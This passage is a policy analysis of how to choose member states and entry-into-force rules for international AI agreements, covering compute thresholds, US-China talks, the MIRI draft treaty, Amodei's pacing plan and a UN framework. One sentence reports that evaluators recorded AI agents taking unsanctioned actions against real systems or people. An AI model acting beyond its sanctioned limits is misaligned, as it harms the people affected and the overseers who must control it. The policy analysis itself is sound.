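Arms control has many such failures. Governments have discussed a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons since the 1990s without starting serious negotiations. The five recognised nuclear powers have held regular talks since 2010, but the Arms Control Association says these have produced no tangible results on disarmament. No treaty has limited the arsenals of the United States, Russia and China together.

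A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose governments consider 20 treaties that would need every major holder to join. In five cases the holders already want to stop, so they sign and comply. In the other 15 they want to keep their weapons, and they sign only two treaties, one of which later collapses. A historian who studies the seven signed treaties finds six successes, or 86%. The success rate across all 20 attempts is 30%, and only one of the six successes made holders give up something they wanted to keep.

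The bias also affects comparisons between entry-into-force rules. Treaties that require every holder to join may look effective partly because unwilling holders kept other such treaties from being written. Unusually, governments finished the CTBT's text and opened it for signature before the required states had decided whether to join, so its failure is visible. If India and the other holdouts had blocked the text, there would be no failed treaty to study.

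## Working out the smallest useful coalition for frontier AI

An agreement's minimum effective coalition is the smallest set of states whose joint compliance would achieve its purpose even if every other state stayed out. An analyst can work it out in five steps:

1. State the purpose in terms that someone could later check, such as delaying a given level of capability by at least a year.
2. Name the activity that members would have to limit or carry out.
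3. List the states where someone can do this now, and those where someone could within the agreement's life.
4. Add the states that control inputs the activity cannot do without.
5. Take each state off the list in turn, assume that the others comply, and ask whether the agreement would still achieve its purpose.

A state is pivotal if the agreement would fail without it. The smallest useful coalition must include every pivotal state and can leave out any state whose absence would make no difference.

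Groups of states need the same test, because some states can substitute for each other. Suppose a state outside the agreement needs both machines from country A and chemicals from country B to build a chip factory. Either supplier can stop the factory by refusing to sell, so the agreement needs at least one of them, and negotiators can recruit whichever is easier to persuade.

### Thresholds based on compute

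Negotiators also need a rule that the agreement enters into force only after the pivotal states ratify it. They could copy the ozone treaty and require that members together hold a minimum share of the regulated activity, in this case the world's AI compute.

A state with share s can block the treaty alone if the required share T is greater than 1 − s, because the other states together hold only 1 − s. The United States, with 72%, can block any treaty with a required share above 28%, while China, with about 10%, can do so only if the required share is above about 90%.

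| Required share | Who could meet it | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | The United States by itself | The United States |
| 80% | The United States and China, or the United States and others with 8 of the remaining 18 points | The United States |
| 91% | The United States, China and others with 9 of the 18 points | The United States, China and any other state above 9% |
| 95% | The United States, China and others with 13 of the 18 points | The United States, China and any other state above 5% |

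A two-thirds rule suited the ozone treaty because many countries used CFCs. In an AI treaty, the United States would meet the same rule alone, and no other state's ratification would affect whether it was met.

A threshold high enough to require China also lets smaller holders block the treaty by acting together. At 91%, any group with more than 9 of the remaining 18 points could do so, and at 95%, any group with more than 5 could. Some of those points belong to Taiwan, which might not be allowed to ratify. If it were excluded and held more than 5%, a 95% threshold could never be met.

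Estimates that allow for smuggling put China's share between 7% and 14%, so China's membership could become necessary at a threshold anywhere from 86% to 93%. A dispute about smuggled chips could decide whether a treaty with a 91% threshold was in force without China.

The result would change again if negotiators counted notable AI models released in 2025. The United States could not meet a two-thirds rule alone, and China would be necessary as long as all other countries together had produced fewer than 11 such models. But a government that wanted more influence could encourage its companies to release many minor models.

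### Named states and mixed rules

The simplest way to ensure that an agreement takes effect only if both China and the United States join is to name them in it. A list of names requires no data, and the required states stay the same when someone builds a data centre. But each named state can block the agreement, as the 44-state list in the test-ban treaty showed, so the list should include only states that fail the removal test.

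A mixed rule could require the United States, China and enough other states to bring the total to 85%. The others would need to supply 3 of their 18 percentage points, so none of them could block the treaty alone unless it held more than 15. States would still have to agree on the figures, but an error of a few points would no longer decide whether China had to join.

Negotiators could also describe the required states instead of naming them. Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company based there has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold taken from a California law. A treaty could require ratification by every state that meets this description. The list would change as new states qualified, which is useful for deciding whom to recruit later but risky for entry into force, because a new state could cross the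 threshold during ratification and then block the treaty by not ratifying it. Fixing the list on the day the treaty opens for signature would prevent that.

### How the coalition changes with the purpose

The procedure gives quite different results for three possible agreements.

| Step | Delaying a dangerous capability | Sharing incident reports | Limiting autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Very large training runs | Reporting failures and near misses | Fielding weapons that choose their own targets |
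| States able to do it now | The United States and China | States with developers or testing bodies | Many states with armed drones |
| Essential inputs | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | None that another state controls | Drones and parts from exporters |
| Smallest coalition | Both leaders, plus chip suppliers for a longer delay | Any two states with incidents to report | The rivals in a region and their suppliers |
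| Suitable rule | Named states | Two ratifications | Limits that apply only between states that have ratified |

A coalition can delay a dangerous capability only until the most advanced outsider catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take about six months if China stayed out and a couple of years if it joined. A one-year delay therefore requires both the United States and China, but no other single state is essential.

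A five-year delay needs more members, including Taiwan and the Netherlands. Otherwise, outsiders could keep buying advanced chips from Taiwan or buy Dutch machines to make their own, though building an industry would take them years. Taiwan would not have to ratify the agreement, since it could apply the same export rules under its own law, as it did with the ozone treaty's limits.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, which they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do. The coalition would then need to include countries with strong researchers but no frontier developer, such as the United Kingdom, France and Canada.

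Sharing incident reports can be useful between just two governments, so no particular state has to join. The most valuable members are those that see failures early, and they include at least one state without a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

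The United States and China have already agreed to set up an AI incident channel, which the White House announced in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) both report it, so the evidence does not rest on one government's account. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

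Agreeing on what to report may be harder than finding members. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison which found that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models define reportable harms differently, and that neither requires developers to report near misses. Governments will also be tempted to hide embarrassing failures. Members could counter this by sharing detailed reports only with states that submit their own, while still warning everyone about urgent dangers.

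The United States and China are enough for an agreement limiting autonomous weapons if the aim is to keep AI from starting a war between them. The understanding on human involvement that AsiaOne reported in November concerns only these two countries. In September they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

A treaty limiting cheap drones would need different members from one on frontier AI. If Russia stayed out, its neighbours would have the same reason to refuse limits as the five that left the landmine convention. India would be very unlikely to accept limits unless Pakistan did. Drone exporters such as Türkiye and Iran would also have to join, or buyers could get round the limits. The treaty could therefore be written to apply only between states that have ratified it. Many governments joined the 1925 ban on chemical weapons in war on similar terms, reserving the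 right to use gas against states outside it. Compute shares would be useless for identifying the states this treaty needs, because small drones can run on models far behind the frontier.

### Proposals that begin with the two leaders

Several writers want the United States and China to agree first. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), published before the September talks, argues that defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research could help the two governments keep AI under human control while they compete. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance.

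Progress so far has been modest. Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but the article does not say what the guardrails would require. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would help each side regulate its own developers but would not limit what they build.

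The main objection is that China may refuse to restrain itself while it is behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade. The threat might have some effect, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

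A threat works only if accepting the deal removes it. Suppose China would lose 3 from restraint and 5 from trade restrictions. Accepting leaves it 2 better off if the restrictions then end, but 3 worse off if they continue either way. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the fragile détente. China has little reason to offer restraint in exchange for chips unless it believes restraint would end the curbs.

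Whether the United States and China can agree on a treaty depends at least as much on the form of the limit as on the threat. A fixed ratio of compute would preserve the American lead, much as the Washington Naval Treaty limited Japan to a smaller fleet. A common ceiling on training runs would let China catch up, perhaps within months. China would probably prefer the ceiling and the United States the ratio, so they could fail to agree on a treaty even if they agreed about the threat.

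### The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Scher and colleagues' agreement also starts with the United States and China but is much stricter. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

Two states would govern the agreement, but these limits would achieve their purpose only if almost every state took part. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of top speed would pass the lower threshold in about 18 days but need about five years to reach the upper one, so the chip limit stops anyone from quickly training a banned model in secret. But universities and companies in many countries could own 17 such chips, and each of those countries would have to admit inspectors or shut the machines down.

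Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow the two leaders. Members would offer security and access to AI for permitted uses, and would use export controls and economic sanctions against states that refused to join. If these measures failed, members could take further steps to disrupt a dangerous project. The draft relies on a few powerful states coercing the rest, and it could cause a serious conflict if a state that refused had nuclear weapons.

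The most immediate objection is that neither leader wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede this and suggest building up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't show that governments will accept the later stages, which require them to give up far more. Early cooperation would help most if it produced evidence that changed governments' view of the danger.

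### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September, he proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, independent evaluators would work inside frontier companies with employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree, with government support, on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

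Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) added an outline for legislation covering risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems building their successors, and the pace of frontier development. The United States could apply such a law to most leading developers on its own, but its current policy is far weaker. According to Tanner and colleagues, a June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing a model, but rules out mandatory licensing.

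Under the plan, chip export controls would hold China back while the United States sought China's cooperation. Amodei rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model might not give China military dominance, since manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

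Amodei replies that coordinated pacing can provide more time without giving up the American lead. That is plausible for a short slowdown, but Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, and Chinese models have recently lagged by about seven months on average. An American delay longer than that would let China catch up unless export controls widened the gap or China slowed down as well. Amodei says the steps need not come in order, and the risk of China catching up is a strong reason to pursue the step involving China early.

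### Coalitions without China

A US-led group could use its members' control of chip supplies to hold outsiders back. It would need Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the main trading hubs. Pax Silica already includes several of these countries. Tanner and colleagues describe a planned system for recording the origin of chips and other goods, starting with Panama's ports and customs service. If it worked, it would make shipments easier for officials to trace.

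Such a group would do little by itself to make frontier AI safer, because it would restrict the country with 10% of the world's compute and leave the one with 72% unrestricted. A larger lead could give American developers time to be careful, as the group's supporters can argue, but it would improve safety only if something made developers use the time that way. A chip coalition therefore needs domestic rules like Amodei's before it can reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

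Countries that host no frontier developer could also form a coalition. They would need the European Union, since access to its market is their best means of influencing foreign companies. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Anton Leicht, who doubts that this would work. He cites repeated delays in applying the EU's AI Act and the US government's refusal to accept limits on its developers. He thinks these countries should concentrate on how people use AI.

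The disagreement is partly about whether developers would build a safer model for everyone or just write extra documents for Europe. Developers can easily vary paperwork by country, so European rules on documentation may change little elsewhere. Rules that affect how a company trains its model are more likely to have effects outside Europe, because maintaining separate models for each market would be expensive. A developer could also withhold the model from Europe, and this becomes more likely as the cost of complying rises.

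Schwab and colleagues accept that these countries cannot write a treaty that binds frontier companies, but argue that they could create the common tests and reporting systems to support one before the leading AI states agree on anything. IFP likewise recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop verification methods together. Such a coalition cannot delay a dangerous capability, but it could make a later agreement between the leading states easier to carry out. The United Kingdom seems a natural member because, as Chatham House observes, it belongs to Pax Silica and has channels to both Washington and Beijing.

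### A UN framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Every state could take part. Beyond its legitimacy, the framework would have no obvious way to influence states that stayed out, since the UN controls neither chips nor a large market.

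American opposition is the main obstacle. Four days before Guterres spoke, Trump told leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States could block the framework if the UN waited for consensus. A majority in the General Assembly could adopt it anyway, but it would not bind the United States, which has most of the world's compute.

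Supporters can answer that a framework would still be useful without the United States. Costa Rica, for example, has proposed finishing a basic set of shared terms and reporting formats by 2027. Oweke also thinks member states could go further by using the UN's review of its Global Digital Compact, which will run between October 2027 and August 2028, to start negotiating a legal instrument on AI.

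The timetable is tight, however. Guterres's deadline would fall in November 2027, and governments that waited for that review might only be starting to negotiate a binding text by then. The UN's Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate covers no meetings after that. Governments could realistically agree on a statement of principles by November 2027, but not on a treaty that limits frontier developers.

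### How membership has to grow

Any coalition that works today will become too small if the activity it limits gets cheaper. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 10²⁷ operations to train. The table assumes that better algorithms keep cutting this requirement by a factor of three each year (the rate Scher and colleagues use), chips stay at their 2025 price, and each training run lasts 100 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
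|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | $9 billion |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $1 billion |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | $110 million |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 400 | $12 million |

At first, only a few countries could host such a project. After four years, a medium-sized company could afford it. After six years, a treaty whose membership had not changed would still cover most of the world's compute, but it would no longer stop outsiders from building the model.

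The parties to an AI agreement would therefore need to review both the limit and the membership at least once a year. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years, and in that time the compute requirement would fall 243-fold at this rate.

At each annual review, members would also have to anticipate changes before the next one. If the required capacity falls threefold in a year while a country's largest data centre grows 2.5-fold, the ratio between them shrinks 7.5-fold. Members would therefore need to start recruiting a country when its largest site reached about 13% of the required capacity, or roughly 39,000 H100s in the first year of the example. They should also count sites under construction, because developers can finish some of them within months.

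Some changes will come too suddenly to wait for an annual meeting. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. An advance of that size would bring almost two years of expected efficiency gains at once. A good review clause would let any party call an emergency meeting after such a discovery, after the release of a much more capable open-weight model, or when a non-member started building a very large data centre.

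The parties must also be able to act on what they find. Waiting for every member to ratify a new limit could take years. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratification. An AI agreement could likewise let a small council lower the compute ceiling, and require ratification only for new kinds of obligation. States that join later will want seats on that council, especially if they are giving up something valuable.

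Adding members cannot keep a capability out of reach forever. Officials might be able to track the chips while building it takes hundreds of thousands of them, but if 400 were enough, a smuggler could move them in a few shipments. The review clause should therefore require the parties to decide, well before so few chips are enough, whether they can still restrict the capability. If they can't, the agreement needs a new purpose, such as defending against misuse, and the procedure for choosing its members has to start again.
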